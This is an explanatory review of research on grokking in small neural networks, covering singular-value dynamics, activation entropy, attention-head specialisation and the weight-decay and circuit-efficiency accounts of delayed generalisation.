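The results for query matrices are different. An attention head scores a position by comparing a query vector with a key vector, which the query and key matrices produce. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (Xu, 2026), a single-author preprint, tracked the singular values of these matrices in two-layer transformers trained on half of the pairs for P = 97.

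In one run on modular addition, the events came in this order:

| Step | Event in the query matrix or test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1,400 | The gap between the second and third singular values shrinks |
| 1,700 | The largest two singular values nearly meet |
| 2,800 | One singular value dominates |
| 3,100 | The network groks |

Xu normally defines the grokking step as the point when test accuracy reaches 90%. In all 12 of his grokking runs, which covered addition, subtraction, multiplication and a sum of squares, the gap between the two largest singular values reached a minimum of 0.002 to 0.02 and then grew by a factor of 15 to 25 before test accuracy rose.

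Xu argues that when two singular values are nearly equal, the matrix's main directions are unstable. If the values are exactly equal, their directions are not unique, because any rotation of the pair fits equally well. Near a tie, a small change to the weights can therefore turn the directions by a large angle. Once one value becomes clearly larger, its direction settles, and on this account the network can then generalise.

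The near-tie is weaker evidence than it seems, because the gap is an absolute difference and could have narrowed simply through the whole matrix shrinking. With the learning rate and weight decay in these runs, decay alone would shrink every singular value to about 18% of its initial size by step 1,700. Query matrices of the same size in Xu's later work start with gaps of about 0.03 between their largest singular values. Decay alone would reduce such a gap to about 0.005, well within the range he found. The ratio σ₁/σ₂ would show whether the two values also moved closer relative to their size.

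Decay never widens a gap, so it cannot explain why the gap later grows. The minimum is so small that growing 15 to 25 times brings the gap only to somewhere between 0.03 and 0.5. Whether a gap of that size amounts to dominance depends on how large σ₁ was at the time.

The prediction of equal pairs concerns the neuron-logit map, so a dominant singular value in a query matrix does not conflict with it. Some query matrices need very few directions. In the one-layer transformer of Nanda and colleagues, only the query from the equals sign affects the answer, and the equals sign has the same vector for every input. Gradient updates to the query matrix therefore act mainly on that one vector, and weight decay should remove most of the rest of the matrix. The matrix would end up close to rank one on any task with this input format, whether or not the model learns Fourier features.

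This argument shows that the architecture alone can produce a dominant singular value, but it does not carry over directly to Xu's network, which has no equals sign and computes its queries from the numbers instead.

### Brackets and commands

*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026), another single-author preprint, repeated the analysis on two tasks unrelated to modular arithmetic. In the Dyck task, a transformer trained on only 50 sequences reads a sequence of 24 brackets and reports how deeply nested each position is. In the SCAN task, a transformer trained on 2,048 examples translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions.

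On both tasks, the gap between the two largest singular values of the query matrix was still small at the grokking step and kept growing long afterwards.

| | Dyck | SCAN |
|---|---|---|
| Grokking step (95% test accuracy), three seeds | 600 to 1,400 | 2,500 to 4,000 |
| Gap σ₁ − σ₂ at the start | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Gap at the end of training | Up to 1.89 | 0.19 to 0.62 |
| Gap without weight decay, whole run | 0.03 to 0.14 | 0.003 to 0.033 |

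In the clearest case, a Dyck run, the three largest singular values started at about 1.39, 1.36 and 1.34. By step 20,000 the largest was about 1.24 and the second had fallen below 0.001, so the matrix was almost exactly rank one. The networks without weight decay did not grok, and the gaps between their singular values stayed close to where they began.

Xu concludes that on these tasks a dominant singular value results from weight decay acting on a network that has already generalised. This revises his account of modular arithmetic, in which one value had to dominate before the network could grok. The evidence from Dyck and SCAN shows that generalisation does not always require such dominance.

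The contrast between the tasks may be smaller than the two timelines suggest. Xu stopped the modular runs once test accuracy had exceeded 98% at three evaluations in a row, shortly after they grokked, whereas the Dyck run lasted more than 30 times as long as it took to grok. The modular runs therefore ended too early to tell whether their gaps would also have kept growing, and the widening seen by then might be minor compared with what would have followed. Measuring how much of the concentration comes late in modular addition would require continuing those runs for tens of thousands of steps.

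### Weights, displacement and updates

Several claims about low-dimensional grokking are about the path the weights take during training, not the weights themselves. W₀ denotes a matrix at the start of training, and Wₜ denotes the same matrix at step t. With this notation, researchers have taken singular values of three different objects.

| Object | What they decompose | What a dominant singular value means |
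|---|---|---|
| Weights | The matrix Wₜ | The layer acts mainly along one direction |
| Displacement | The changes Wₜ − W₀ at many steps, each written out as one row of a table | The weights have moved mostly along a straight line |
| Successive updates | The last few changes from one saved step to the next, each written out as one row | The weights have recently been moving along a straight line |

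The effective rank of the weights and the dimensionality of the training path can differ widely for the same run. Suppose there were no gradient updates and weight decay simply shrank a random matrix. All its singular values would shrink by the same factor, so the matrix would stay full-rank and its effective rank would not change. Yet every displacement and every update would be a multiple of the starting matrix, so the path would be one-dimensional.

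In the modular runs, Xu found that one direction explained 68% to 83% of the variance in the displacement of the attention weights, far more than in a random walk with steps of the same size. Steady shrinkage also produces a straight path, however, so a random walk is not the most demanding comparison. The weights moved in an orderly way, but this does not imply that the query matrices, or any others, became low-rank.

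Xu measured the gap between the second and third squared singular values in windows of ten successive updates. In all 12 grokking runs, this gap shrank by a factor of 15 to 111 before the network grokked. The gap again depends on the scale of the updates. If all ten updates became six times smaller, the gap would be 36 times smaller, even though their relative spread across directions would be unchanged.

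Xu compared each run's main update directions with the next one down, using a ratio that does not depend on scale. The ratio averaged 1.40 before grokking and 2.83 in matched runs without weight decay, which did not generalise. Unexpectedly, the updates were more concentrated in the networks that only memorised, so concentrated updates are not a sign that a network is building a low-rank solution.

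*Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (2026) reports the same fall in 12 of 12 grokking runs and describes it as the first two directions separating from the rest. But a smaller gap between the second and third values means that the second direction has become harder to distinguish from the third, not easier. Both papers also mention one exception among their controls, at step 41,700, but Xu counts it among the runs without weight decay, while the other paper places it in a run with weight decay on a task that the network never learned. Either way, the fall still distinguishes grokking runs from non-grokking runs, but the counts for individual control groups are unreliable.

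### The spectrum of activations

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) studied a fourth object, activations, in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*. For 512 training examples, they collected the vectors of 128 values from which a one-layer transformer computes its logits, and measured the share of variance along each principal direction. They then divided the spectral entropy of these shares by ln 128, its largest possible value. The result is 1 if the variance is equal in every direction and 0 if it all lies along one.

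These values are not comparable with the entropy of a weight matrix, because variance corresponds to squared singular values, which gives directions with small singular values much less influence. The activations also depend on the network's inputs, so they can vary along only a few directions even if the weights have high rank.

Across ten runs trained on 20% of the pairs for P = 97, the normalised entropy fell from about 0.78 at the start to an average of 0.609 at the grokking step, when test accuracy reached 99%. This is equivalent to going from about 44 equally strong directions to about 19. The grokking step came at step 14,360 on average. In every run, the entropy began to fall rapidly before then, on average 1,020 steps earlier. Because the accuracy threshold is so high, some of that interval may overlap with the rise in test accuracy.

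Truong and colleagues' figure of 0.609 describes a typical run. It is the average entropy at the grokking step, which ranged from 0.584 to 0.654. They treat it as a critical value that every run crosses before it generalises, but the entropy fell steadily, so a run that grokked at 0.654 had not yet reached 0.609.

### Entropy and Fourier structure

To check whether the falling entropy reflects the Fourier circuit, Truong and colleagues also measured Fourier alignment. They took the ten directions with the most variance, found the sine or cosine of a + b that correlated best with the activations along each one, and averaged the ten correlations. Five runs gave these mean values:

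| Point in training | Fourier alignment |
|---|---|
| Start | 0.115 |
| End of memorisation, around step 200 | 0.25 |
| Grokking step, 14,260 on average | 0.62 |
| More than 2,000 steps after grokking | 0.62 |

About 27% of the rise in alignment had occurred by the time the network memorised its training data. The rest occurred between then and the grokking step, when the network reached 99% test accuracy. By this measure, the main activation directions did not become more wave-like afterwards. The early part of the rise fits He and colleagues' finding that some Fourier structure appears during memorisation.

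Before the grokking step, entropy and Fourier alignment had a mean correlation of −0.82 across five runs, ranging from −0.86 to −0.76. Truong and colleagues conclude that entropy can detect Fourier structure without a list of frequencies. The correlation supports this only weakly, because any two quantities that drift steadily in opposite directions over a run will be strongly correlated, whether or not they have a common cause. Their very small p-values do not solve this problem, because neighbouring checkpoints of one run are not independent observations.

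Their control experiment shows that activations can concentrate in a few directions that are useless for new examples. They trained a network without attention on addition mod 41. After it memorised its training pairs, its entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, much further than in the transformers. But its test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps, and its Fourier alignment never exceeded about 0.05.

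He and colleagues, Tian, and Manning-Coe and colleagues all trained networks without attention that learned Fourier features, so Truong and colleagues' suggestion that such networks are poorly suited to learning them cannot be true in general. All 15 of the squaring networks that Mehendale and Chopra trained on addition mod 97 also grokked. The control still shows that falling entropy does not guarantee generalisation, but it is better evidence about this network and its settings than about the role of attention.

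The entropy fell by a further 0.039, or about 6%, after the transformers had grokked. Truong and colleagues describe this as slow refinement, but the entropy fell faster after the grokking step than before it, by about 0.036 per thousand steps compared with an average of 0.012. At the faster rate, a fall of 0.039 takes only about 1,100 steps, so most of these runs must have ended soon after they grokked. The recorded fall in entropy was 81% complete by the grokking step, but that share would have been lower if training had continued and the entropy had kept falling.

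## How attention heads come to do different jobs

In the trained network that Nanda and colleagues studied, two of the four attention heads multiply sines and cosines, and the other two together strengthen the signal from the embedding. Several studies have followed heads through training on other tasks, and in most of them a head takes on its job while the training loss is falling. The main exception is a network that sorts lists, whose heads seem to take on different jobs only after the network has learned to sort.

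### Two jobs for four heads

Each head in the modular addition network splits its attention between a and b. Nanda and colleagues found that the share going to a is close to

share of a = ½ + α(cos(wa) − cos(wb)) + β(sin(wa) − sin(wb))

where w = 2πk/113 and each head has its own k, α and β.

| Head | Frequency k | α | β | Variance explained | Job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | −0.26 | −0.14 | 99.0% | Multiplies |
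| 1 | 42 | 0.27 | −0.04 | 98.5% | Amplifies, with head 3 |
| 2 | 52 | 0.29 | −0.05 | 99.1% | Multiplies |
| 3 | 42 | −0.26 | 0.04 | 97.9% | Amplifies, with head 1 |

For 50 + 80, the formula has head 0 putting about 66% of its attention on 50 and 34% on 80. For 80 + 50, the head still puts about 66% on 50, because the split depends on the numbers and not their positions.

The formula has this form because the query always comes from the equals sign. A head's score for a number depends only on that number, so a list of 113 scores describes the head. In each head, this list is close to a wave of a single frequency, which explains between 92% and 99% of its variance. The head uses an S-shaped curve to convert the difference between its two scores into a share. The curve bends noticeably over the range of these differences, about −5 to 5, but a straight line still explains 97.5% of the variance.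 When Nanda and colleagues replaced the curve with the line, the test loss fell slightly, from 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.12 × 10⁻⁷.

A head's job also depends on what it passes on. If v(x) is the transformed copy of the vector for x, the head outputs

½(v(a) + v(b)) + (share of a − ½) × (v(a) − v(b))

In heads 0 and 2, v(x) consists almost entirely of waves at the head's own frequency, so the second term multiplies waves by waves. To see the result in a simple case, let β = 0 and let v(x) be the point (cos(wx), sin(wx)). The second term becomes

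2α sin²(w(a − b)/2) × (1 − cos(w(a + b)), −sin(w(a + b)))

This contains the cosine and sine of the summed angle, which the Fourier algorithm needs. The factor in front is zero when a = b and largest when a and b are opposite each other on the circle. The first term is the midpoint of the two points, which is zero when they are opposite. A multiplying head therefore contributes most where the pizza algorithm fails. This may be why Zhong and colleagues found that scores depended less on a − b in their network with ordinary attention.

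Heads 1 and 3 pass on almost identical vectors, which contain all five key frequencies. Their α values nearly cancel each other, as do their β values, so their attention weights on a always add up to between 0.98 and 1.02. Together they output almost exactly v(a) + v(b), as two heads would if each always split its attention equally between a and b. Nanda and colleagues speculate that weight decay keeps the embedding small and that the network uses these two heads to make up for it.

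Frequencies 14, 41 and 42 have no multiplying head, so attention only adds the vectors for a and b, and the hidden neurons have to form the products, as in the pizza algorithm. The standard example of a clock network therefore mixes the clock and pizza algorithms, which makes the dispute over whether true clocks exist less sharp.

### What the finished heads imply about timing

The findings above describe the end of training. Nanda and colleagues' progress measures use the logits, the embedding, the neuron-logit map and the total size of the weights. These measures do not distinguish between heads, so they do not show when each head began doing its job.

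Heads 0 and 2 probably become useful as multipliers only after the fitting step. The excluded loss shows that the network answers without the key frequencies while it is memorising, so products at frequencies 35 and 52 cannot matter much to its answers then. The network still needs its heads while memorising, because information about a and b can reach the equals sign only through attention. In the finished network, setting the output of all four heads to zero raises the loss to 24.3, far worse than guessing.

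This would make their specialisation late in the weak sense. Whether it is also late in the strong sense depends on how much of it happens during circuit formation and how much during clean-up. Fitting the attention formula to the weights saved at each stage of the run would show this. The dominant singular value that Xu found in query matrices shows only that a head has become simpler, not what the head does.

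### Clustering heads

Odonnat, Bouaziz and Cabannes (2024), in *Clustering Head*, tracked a network's only attention head throughout training on a related task, sparse modular addition. The network reads 12 symbols and must give the sum of the first five modulo 2 or 3, ignoring the other seven. A layer of hidden neurons follows the attention head. In the main experiments every vector has only two coordinates, so the researchers could plot each stage of the computation on a plane.

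In the ideal solution, which the paper calls a clustering head, the head attends equally to the first five positions and to no others. It then maps sequences to the same point if their first five symbols differ only in order. With two symbols, 0 and 1, this gives six clusters, one for each possible number of ones. The hidden neurons only have to learn which clusters mean 0 and which mean 1.

The loss fell in two steps. In the run that Odonnat and colleagues illustrate, the sequences showed no clear structure at epoch 244 but had formed clusters by epoch 260, during the first drop. The second drop came between about epochs 340 and 365, when the hidden neurons learned to label the clusters. The weights moved rapidly during the first drop, and the neurons' weights changed steadily through the second. *A Mechanistic Study of Transformers Training Dynamics*, a 2026 conference paper on the same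 task, also reports clustering heads and two-stage learning.

The head therefore took on its job during a drop in training loss, before the network could solve the task. The time this took varied widely with small changes in the training settings. The initial weights also mattered, since the final attention pattern resembled the head's random starting pattern. In many runs the head kept some attention on the seven irrelevant symbols, but this did no harm because a later matrix mapped them all to nearly the same point. An attention map alone can therefore make a head look less specialised than it is.

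Because a network with one head cannot show how heads come to differ, researchers have studied this in language models and in small networks with several heads.

### Syntactic and induction heads

BERT is a language model that learns to fill in hidden words. Some of its heads specialise in grammatical relations, for example by attending from an object to its verb. Researchers measure this specialisation on sentences with known grammatical structure, by checking how often a head's strongest attention links a word to the word it depends on. The best head's share of correct links is called the unlabelled attachment score. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that this structure emerges alongside a sharp drop in loss, according to *Attention Head Specialization* (Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026), which uses the same score.

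An older example is the induction head, which Olsson and colleagues described in 2022. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and copies what came next. After "A B … A", it predicts B. Catteau and colleagues connect these heads with in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its input without changing its weights. They add that specialised mechanisms emerge at distinct stages of training, which only sometimes coincide with drops in the training loss.

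Hoogland and colleagues (2025) and Wang and colleagues (2025) traced such stages in small language models. According to the summary of their results in *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026), attention first learns which symbols tend to follow one another, then longer sequences and induction, so the easier patterns come first.

These findings are consistent with the idea of a late clean-up in grokking, because a drop in training loss means something different there than in ordinary language-model training. Ordinary training has no long plateau before generalisation, so when the training loss drops, performance on new text also improves. In a grokking run, the training loss has already fallen by the time the network generalises, so the heads that help it generalise cannot become useful during a large drop in training loss. A comparison of the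 two settings should therefore test whether heads specialise as performance on new examples improves.

### The local learning coefficient

Measures such as the attachment score require researchers to know which job they are looking for. Wang and colleagues instead used a version of the local learning coefficient, which estimates how complex a network's current solution is.

The local learning coefficient, λ, describes how the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε above the current loss shrinks as ε shrinks. The volume is roughly proportional to ε^λ. If a network has two weights and the loss rises with the square of the distance from the current setting, these settings form a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ = 1. If the second weight has no effect on the loss, they form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ = ½. A lower coefficient means that the loss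 constrains the weights less tightly, which counts as a simpler solution.

The refined local learning coefficient applies the same idea to one part of the network, such as a single head, or to the loss on one type of data. Measuring it for each head during training gives a separate curve for each, and diverging curves suggest that the heads are differentiating. Heads with similar curves may still do different jobs, since those jobs could be equally complex.

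### Heads that divide the work after learning to sort

In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) studied a one-layer transformer with attention but no hidden neurons. At the end of training, its heads mainly perform vocabulary-splitting, where different heads handle different ranges of numbers, and copy-suppression, where a head lowers the scores of symbols it attends to.

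The same two researchers describe the timing in a blog post, *Measuring structure development in algorithmic transformers*. The network reads ten different numbers between 0 and 50 and must then list them in order. To measure specialisation, the researchers compared two matrices for each pair of heads. One records which numbers attend to which, and the other how attending to a number changes the scores of possible next numbers. For matrices V and W with entries Vᵢⱼ and Wᵢⱼ, the overlap is

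overlap = 1 − (sum of |Vᵢⱼ − Wᵢⱼ|) / (sum of |Vᵢⱼ| + |Wᵢⱼ|)

The overlap is 1 for identical matrices and 0 for matrices with no non-zero entries in the same positions. It is also 0 if one matrix is the exact negative of the other, so two heads can have a low overlap even if they handle the same numbers.

In a version with one head, accuracy reached 100% around step 100. Around step 1,000, the local learning coefficient of the whole network began to fall while accuracy stayed the same. In the network with two heads, the coefficient also began to fall around step 1,000. The overlap between the heads was highest when the coefficient peaked and fell with it, as each head came to handle its own ranges of numbers. If two heads learn to sort about as fast as one, most of this specialisation happened long after the network had reached full accuracy.

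As in clean-up, the network replaces a working solution with a simpler one, but test accuracy does not jump. A network that can already sort gains no accuracy from splitting the numbers between its heads, so this kind of specialisation could be common in networks that never grok. The researchers also say they lack conclusive evidence that specialisation causes the coefficient to fall.

Larger versions of the network reorganised for longer. With three heads, all three at first divided the numbers among themselves. The third then stopped covering its range and became roughly the negative of the other two combined. With four heads, a similar change came around step 5,000, and another head reached its final form only around step 100,000. A measurement at any single step could therefore misrepresent the heads' eventual jobs.

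Urdshals and Urdshals report in their paper that vocabulary-splitting appears with or without weight decay. In the blog post, a two-head network with neither weight decay nor layer normalisation also reached 100% accuracy, but its solution was noisier and its heads still overlapped by about 0.6. Noise in the training data had a larger effect. When the researchers randomly swapped neighbouring numbers in the sorted lists, the heads no longer split the numbers between them, and one head became roughly the negative of the other.

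The same experiments give another reason to be cautious about treating a fall in rank as a sign of learning. In a network without layer normalisation, the combined rank of the heads' matrices fell steeply around step 100, before the network could sort. The rank stayed constant in networks without weight decay, even though their heads specialised.

### Why heads start out alike

*Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) describes a task that requires several attention patterns, some more important than others. All the heads first learned the most important pattern, and individual heads then specialised in the others, one stage at a time.

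Sagitova and colleagues explain this sequence with a simplified model that lets them analyse the heads mathematically. Each input is a sequence of D-dimensional vectors of random noise, one of which, at a random position, also contains a signal. The network has to find that vector and output it. Each head has its own search vector and attends most to the positions that match it best. The network then averages the heads' outputs.

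In one version, the signal has a constant part and a part whose sign flips at random from one sequence to the next. Every head can use the constant part, but a single search vector cannot match both signs of the flipping part. Two heads can solve this by specialising, with one matching the constant part plus the flipping part and the other matching the constant part minus it.

Training has two phases. In the first, all the heads turn towards the constant part, because this lowers the loss fastest for each of them. This brings them close to a saddle, a point where the loss is almost flat but falls in some directions. The heads can leave it only because their random initial weights, or the random choice of training examples, make them slightly different from each other.

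The wait at the saddle occurs because a random search vector initially matches the flipping part with a strength of only about 1/√D, which then grows exponentially. At a growth rate of C, the match becomes appreciable after a time of about ln(√D)/C. Increasing D from 10,000 to 1,000,000 therefore makes the wait about 1.5 times as long, while the time to find the constant part hardly changes. In a simulation with D = 10,000, the heads began to align with the constant part at a time of about 1 and with the flipping part at about 10, with time measured as the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

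When the signal has several varying parts of different strengths, the heads learn them in order from strongest to weakest. With ordinary attention, heads learn combinations of parts rather than one part each, so if there are two parts, four heads can cover the four possible pairs of signs. Some heads change roles during training, starting on the wrong side of a split and moving across later.

Sagitova and colleagues proved that the shared phase comes before specialisation when the constant part of the signal and the initial weights are small. The order was the same in simulations with larger values. They conjectured, but did not prove, that the transition becomes perfectly sharp as D grows.

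Heads can also separate immediately if their initial weights differ in the right way. *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse XOR with Polylogarithmic Parameters* (2025) analyses a task in which the answer depends on two bits among many irrelevant ones. Two heads with opposite initial weights pick out different relevant bits after the first training step. The shared phase therefore results from how training usually starts, and attention doesn't always require it.

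This theory can explain why heads need time to separate, but not why they would do so after the network has fitted its training data, so it explains little about the plateau in grokking. Sagitova and colleagues train on new sequences at every step, so a network at the saddle still makes errors on its training data, whereas training error on the grokking plateau is already close to zero. Their model also has no weight decay and no hidden neurons that could use the heads' output.

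### Thresholds in the amount of data

Catteau and colleagues use the same model to ask how much data heads need before they specialise. They fix a training set of N sequences and look for the weights that minimise the training error plus a penalty on squared weights. They then study how these optimal weights change with the ratio N/D.

When the signal has a constant part and a part that flips sign, and the penalty is strong enough, the heads start to differ at a single threshold in the amount of data. Below it, the best solution has two identical heads, which use only the constant part. Above it, each head is adapted to one sign of the flipping part. The difference between the heads grows continuously from zero, but the curve of test error against data has a kink at the threshold. When the signal has several varying parts, each has its own threshold, and weaker parts require more data.

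A weak penalty allows another solution at intermediate amounts of data, in which the two heads differ only because they fit random fluctuations in the training set. Neither head uses the flipping part. Measuring specialisation by how different the attention patterns look can therefore mislead, because heads in a memorising network could become very different without helping on new examples.

The calculation relies on a method from statistical physics and on a symmetry assumption that no one has proved for this model. In simulations, networks trained from random initial weights reached the predicted solutions.

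Catteau and colleagues also trained small BERT models from scratch on text collections of different sizes, with five runs for each size. They evaluated each model at the point in training when its loss on held-out text was lowest. The attachment score rose sharply over a limited range of sizes, and scores varied more between runs at sizes near this rise. The sharp rise agrees with the theory, but a steep rise in a finite model does not prove that there is a true threshold.

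### Why a data threshold is not a jump in time

A plot of specialisation against the amount of training data uses a separately trained network for each point, while a plot against training steps follows one network. A steep rise in the plot against data means that slightly more data changes which solution is best. It does not show whether a network reaches that solution gradually, suddenly or not at all.

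It is easy to confuse the two when a network sees new examples at every step, because the number of examples and the number of steps then grow together. Catteau and colleagues worked out how they are related in the simplified model, for a signal with no constant part. If the initial weights are very small, the first specialisation in such a run comes at

time ≈ ln(√D/η)/C

where η is the size of the initial weights. If the network instead trains on a fixed dataset with a strong penalty λ, the threshold is

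N/D ≈ λ/C

The time and the amount of data that heads need to specialise both depend on C, which measures how steeply the loss curves downwards when the heads start to separate. When a stronger signal makes C larger, the heads specialise sooner and with less data.

Each of the other quantities affects either the time to specialisation or the data threshold, but not both. Suppose C = 0.5 and λ = 10, so the threshold is 20 sequences per dimension. Making the initial weights 100 times smaller delays specialisation by ln(100)/0.5, or about 9.2 units of time, but leaves the threshold at 20. Doubling λ raises the threshold to 40 but doesn't change the time, because the run on new examples has no penalty.

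The amount of training data stays fixed during a grokking run, so the network cannot cross a data threshold partway through. Such a threshold might help explain why Nanda and colleagues' networks did not generalise when they had too few training pairs, but it cannot explain why a network with enough pairs needs thousands more steps to generalise after fitting its data.

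## What drives the clean-up: weight decay and its rivals

Once a network has fitted its training pairs, the training loss does little to change its weights, yet they keep moving for thousands of steps. The main explanation is weight decay, which favours smaller weights when two solutions produce the same logits. In modular addition, the solution with smaller weights is usually the Fourier circuit. This explanation has passed some demanding tests, but it is incomplete because some networks grok without weight decay.

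### Circuit efficiency

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), Varma, Shah and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits with small weights. They argue that grokking occurs when a memorising and a generalising circuit both fit the training data and the generalising one is more efficient but learned more slowly.

A toy model with two fixed circuits, one generalising and one memorising, illustrates this. On a training pair, each circuit adds 1 to the logit of the right answer. On a test pair, the generalising circuit does the same, but the memorising circuit adds 1 to the logit of a wrong answer. Training changes only the circuits' strengths, g for the generalising circuit and m for the memorising one, and the training loss depends only on g + m.

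The strengths differ in what they cost. In a ReLU network with κ layers and no constant terms, doubling every weight multiplies the output by 2^κ, so making a circuit's output g times as large takes weights g^(1/κ) times as large. The sum of squared weights is therefore

cost = P_G² g^(2/κ) + P_M² m^(2/κ)

where P_G and P_M are the weight norms (the square roots of the sums of squared weights) of the two circuits at strength 1. In one simulation, Varma and colleagues set P_G = 1, P_M = 2 and κ = 1.2, so the exponent 2/κ is 5/3. The table compares three ways of reaching a total strength of 9 with 113 possible answers. All three have the same training loss, about 0.014.

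| Generalising strength g | Memorising strength m | Cost | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 155.8 | 9.0 |
| 9 | 0 | 38.9 | 0.014 |
| 8 | 1 | 36.0 | 0.037 |

The 8 to 1 split gives the lowest possible weight-decay penalty. Some memorisation survives because the first unit of strength adds little to the penalty, even in an inefficient circuit. If κ is 2 or more, each further unit adds no more than the one before, and the efficient circuit takes over completely.

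The toy model also shows how a gradual change inside a network can produce a sudden jump in test accuracy. Suppose strength moves steadily from the memorising circuit to the generalising one, so that the generalising circuit's strength, g, rises from 0 to 8 while the total stays at 9. Test accuracy stays at 0% until g passes 4.5, about 56% of the way to 8, then jumps to 100%. The exact share depends on the chosen numbers, but much of the transfer can happen before test accuracy changes.

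Efficiency alone does not cause the delay. In the simulation, each circuit's strength is the product of two numbers, and the gradient for one number is proportional to the other. Varma and colleagues gave the generalising circuit a starting value of 0.005 and the memorising circuit a starting value of 1, so the generalising circuit barely grew until about step 2,500. With equal starting values, training and test loss fell together. The simulation assumes that the generalising circuit learns slowly, and the researchers list the cause as an open problem.

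They also tracked the two circuits in one randomly chosen run of a real transformer on addition mod 113. They counted the part of the logits made of waves in a + b − c as generalising and the rest as memorising. The weight norm peaked by step 200, when training accuracy was already perfect. By step 1,500 the generalising part of the right answer's logit had overtaken the memorising part, but test loss only began to fall at step 3,500. The true crossover probably came somewhat later than step 1,500, because this method counts some memorised signal on the training pairs as generalising.

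### Grokking in reverse

A memorising circuit has to store more answers as the training set grows, whereas a Fourier circuit can stay the same. Varma and colleagues tested whether this affects the circuits' efficiency, meaning how large a logit they produce with weights of a given size. They trained some networks on random answers, which a network can only memorise, and others on enough of the addition table to leave almost pure Fourier circuits. The memorising networks needed larger weights to produce the same logit when they had more pairs to store, but the generalising networks did not, although efficiency varied considerably between random seeds.

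The two circuits should therefore be equally efficient at some critical dataset size. Below it, weight decay should favour memorisation, even in a network that has already grokked. Varma and colleagues tested this by training networks on the whole addition table and then continuing on a small part of it. Every remaining pair was consistent with the Fourier circuit, and training accuracy stayed at 100%, but test accuracy fell almost to zero if the remaining part was small enough. They call this ungrokking and also observed it on other modular arithmetic and permutation tasks.

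Ungrokking is the best evidence that efficiency matters. The network already had a circuit that answered every training pair correctly, so it did not need another to fit the training data. The threshold was nearly the same at different strengths of weight decay, as the theory predicts, because stronger decay multiplies the weight penalty on both circuits by the same factor.

Near the critical size, the theory allows partial grokking, which Varma and colleagues call semi-grokking. They trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, or 12% to 16% of the table, and at least six clearly ended with middling test accuracy. Others paused before improving further, including one trained on 1,532 pairs that stayed at about 55% for 10 million steps before reaching 100%. Such long waits suggest that the networks Nanda and colleagues trained on 20% of the pairs might have generalised eventually, although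 they had not done so after 40,000 steps.

The critical size also depends on where training starts. A network trained from scratch on about 2,000 pairs reached about 70% test accuracy, but networks that had already grokked kept that accuracy with only 800 to 1,000 pairs. The outcome therefore depends both on how efficient the circuits are and on which ones training can reach from its starting point. Varma and colleagues themselves call the critical size an oversimplified concept.

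### A few neurons that take over

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, found a similar competition in sparse parity, a task without waves. The input is a list of 40 numbers, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of three of them. The network has to learn which three. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons on 1,000 examples.

The part of each network that determined its answers was found by removing neurons, starting with those that had the smallest input weights, and stopping just before any prediction changed. While the network was memorising, this subnetwork was large and dense. When test accuracy jumped, the number of neurons needed fell by orders of magnitude, and by the end of training each of the five networks needed only six or eight.

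The neurons in the final subnetwork had weights no larger than those of the other neurons until shortly before the network grokked. Their weights then grew rapidly, while the rest slowly shrank. Neurons active during memorisation grew slightly at first and then died out.

In this experiment, the generalising circuit visibly grows only around the time test accuracy jumps, whereas in modular addition it forms over a long period beforehand. But Merrill and colleagues identified the circuit by the size of its neurons' weights, which could miss earlier progress because a neuron can come to favour the right three inputs before its weights grow. They also cite Barak and colleagues (2022), who found measurable progress on this task before the jump in accuracy.

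The final subnetworks were not the smallest possible. Merrill and colleagues construct a four-neuron network that computes the parity of three inputs, but none of their trained networks reached this solution. Weight decay penalises the size of the weights and not the number of neurons, so there is no reason to expect it to produce the solution with the fewest neurons.

### Weight norms that fall and weight norms that rise

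If weight decay drives the clean-up, we might expect the total size of the weights to fall as the network generalises. In Nanda and colleagues' main run, the sum of squared weights falls smoothly during circuit formation and faster during clean-up, and they conclude that weight decay is involved in both phases.

In He and colleagues' training run, by contrast, the weight norm was still growing while the test loss dropped, even though they attribute the drop to weight decay removing weaker frequencies. Weight decay became dominant only later, after about step 10,000.

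These findings are compatible because the total norm rises if the dominant frequencies grow faster than the weaker ones shrink. Similarly, a few neurons grew in the parity networks while most of the others decayed. Weight decay can therefore be active even when the total norm rises. The rise does show, however, that test loss can fall without a fall in the total norm.

Several differences between the experiments could explain why the net effect was positive in one and negative in the other:

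- **Initial scale.** A network that starts with small weights has to enlarge them before its logits can be large, whereas one that starts with large weights can fit the data early and shrink afterwards.
- **Amount to memorise.** He and colleagues used about a tenth as many training pairs, so their network probably had less memorised weight to remove.
- **Strength of decay.** Weight decay was five times weaker per step in their run, so gradient updates could outpace it for longer.
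- **Architecture.** Their network had no attention and a much smaller prime, which also changes how large the weights of a Fourier circuit need to be.

Neither experiment varied these one at a time, so the cause is unknown. Sparse parity shows that the task alone does not determine the result. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) also trained networks to compute the parity of three inputs, but used AdamW instead of plain gradient descent, with much stronger weight decay. None of their 15 runs had a delay, and the sum of squared weights rose by 64% to 97% on average after the fitting step.

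### A formula for the delay

The main result of Truong and colleagues is a formula for how long grokking takes:

grokking step − fitting step ≈ (1/γ) × ln(V_fit / V_after)

V_fit is the sum of squared weights at the fitting step, V_after is the same sum after grokking, and γ is the fraction by which the sum shrinks per step. The paper defines both steps by 99% accuracy. The theorem shows only that the delay grows in proportion to the right-hand side, but the paper also uses the formula to predict actual delays.

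The derivation assumes that the loss gradient is zero once a network fits its training data, so only weight decay and random noise move the weights. It also assumes that the logits are roughly linear in the weights near such a solution, that a memorising solution has larger weights than a Fourier one, and that the network generalises once its weights are small enough.

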